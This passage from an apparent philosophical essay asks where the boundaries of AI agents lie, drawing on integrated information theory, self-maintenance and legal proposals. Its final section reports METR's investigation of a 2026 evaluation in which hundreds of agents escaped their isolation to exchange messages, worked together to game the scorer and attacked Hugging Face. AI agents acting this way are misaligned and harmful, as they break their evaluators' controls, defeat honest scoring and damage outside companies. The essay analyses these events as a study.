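Anyone who accepts the measure and the list of elements will get the same border, but someone has to choose which elements to list. When the creature moves, it changes which blocks are above its sensors. If we add its position relative to the block to the list, a loop runs from the motors through the position to the sensors, and a larger set could have a Φ above zero. The imagined maze network raises the same difficulty. It computes in one direction, from picture to move, so it has no border on its own, but it forms a loop with the maze program, and the two together might have one.

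Another objection is that the border can disappear without any change in behaviour. The Sokoban network forms a loop because it passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. For a game of limited length, an engineer could replace the loop with a long network that has a separate copy of the layers for each pass. This network would make the same moves, but its Φ would be zero because each copy would affect only later ones. Supporters can reply that Φ is meant to measure whether a system exists as one thing for itself, not to track behaviour. If so, Φ does not identify the system whose goal moves the boxes.

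Under the theory, the unit in a brain would be a densely connected core rather than the whole person, and it would exclude any one-way pathways to the muscles. Graham Findlay and other supporters of the theory argued in 2024 that a conventional computer has no such unit at the level of the program it runs, even if the program simulates a system that has one. If they are right, neither an instance nor a persona is a unit in Tononi's sense. But an instance can still be a causal unit in Woodward's sense, because shifting Qwen's stored numbers would change what it says about itself.

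A related method measures how far an action is "caused from within". In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) let similar creatures evolve for 30,000 generations and traced the causes of each movement back to sensors or inner elements. Creatures with only one sensor had to rely more on memory, and a larger share of the immediate causes of their movements lay inside them than in creatures that did the same task with two sensors. A harder task did not increase this share in creatures with two sensors. Their inner elements had more connections but were weaker immediate causes than those of creatures with the easy task. The method gives a definite meaning to the condition that an agent must be the source of its actions, and makes it a matter of degree. But it can't be used to find where the creature ends, because Juel and colleagues decided in advance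 which elements were sensors.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) explain why in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. If an outside agent had to draw the line between a system and its environment, something else would have to draw the line around that agent, and so on without end. A living cell, for example, avoids this because its own chemicals make the membrane that holds them in.

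The argument from an endless series is not convincing, because the series would be a problem only if drawing a boundary brought the agent into existence. A geographer can map an island without anyone first mapping the geographer, because the map does not create the coast. Ohmura and colleagues raise a different objection. They think an act can begin inside a system that did not make its own boundary, although we need to know where the boundary is before we can say that anything began inside it. They also report McGregor's complaint that the 2009 definition is hard to express mathematically.

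Even without that argument, self-maintenance is a real difference between a cell and a stone. Judging by self-maintenance gives a different answer about brains than integrated information theory does, because the whole animal can keep itself alive but its brain alone cannot. A language model does very little to maintain itself. Engineers store its weights, replace broken chips and decide when its conversations end. A company, with its staff and computers, comes closer to maintaining itself.

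Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal arrangement that might give AI agents clearer boundaries. They are concerned that the law can deter an AI system only if the penalty falls on whatever had the goals that led to the harm. In their invented example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, works with several other AI systems, and one of them breaks the law. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one culprit or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues would let AI systems run corporations that have money, computing power and identifiable human owners. They predict that the systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and that corporations that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. The surviving corporations would have stable goals and a boundary policed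 by their own members. Nobody has tested this prediction, and human law would have to draw the first boundary.

### Seven hundred agents and one motive

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents acted together without any such arrangement. OpenAI was running a security evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive for the attack seems to have been to find out how the program that scored their work operated, not to steal the answers.

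The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 shared messages and files. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of this material, so fine distinctions between motives are uncertain. But the individual transcripts do suggest an explanation that doesn't require a group motive. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and each of these agents had its own reason to look for a way to deceive the scorer. They could therefore share an aim without forming a single agent, as people waiting for a bus do.

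Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain this way. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the "collective". An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do that. However, some of these agents believed they had already done something that would disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose, and they may have hoped to use the results themselves.

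The group was also somewhat organised. The agent that started the main message board passed its research on to a newcomer with the same task, which chose a name to distinguish itself from the first and then assigned work to many others. This meant the project could continue when one agent took over from another. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents also used words such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to coordinate. They were much more organised than Dennett's termites, but most assignments did not come from the newcomer, so the agents were not all steering by a single map. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

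The agents all believed that the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check. They already had a way to produce answers that would have passed if there was no check. This suggests an experiment. If someone had posted convincing evidence on the message board that the check didn't exist, much of the joint effort, including the attack, would have lost its purpose. If that one message had redirected hundreds of agents, the board would have worked somewhat like the ship's map, and it would make sense to attribute the belief and the plan to the group. If each agent had carried on until it found its own proof, the belief and the plan would belong to the individual agents.

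Nobody tried this. Most plausibly, each agent had its own goal of getting a passing score, while the plan to learn about the scorer by attacking Hugging Face belonged at least partly to the group, since newcomers picked it up from the messages and agents relied on one another's results. The goal and the plan call for different remedies. Cutting off the messages would have ended the joint plan but left each agent with the same goal, and retraining the models might have changed that goal in every agent that ran on them.
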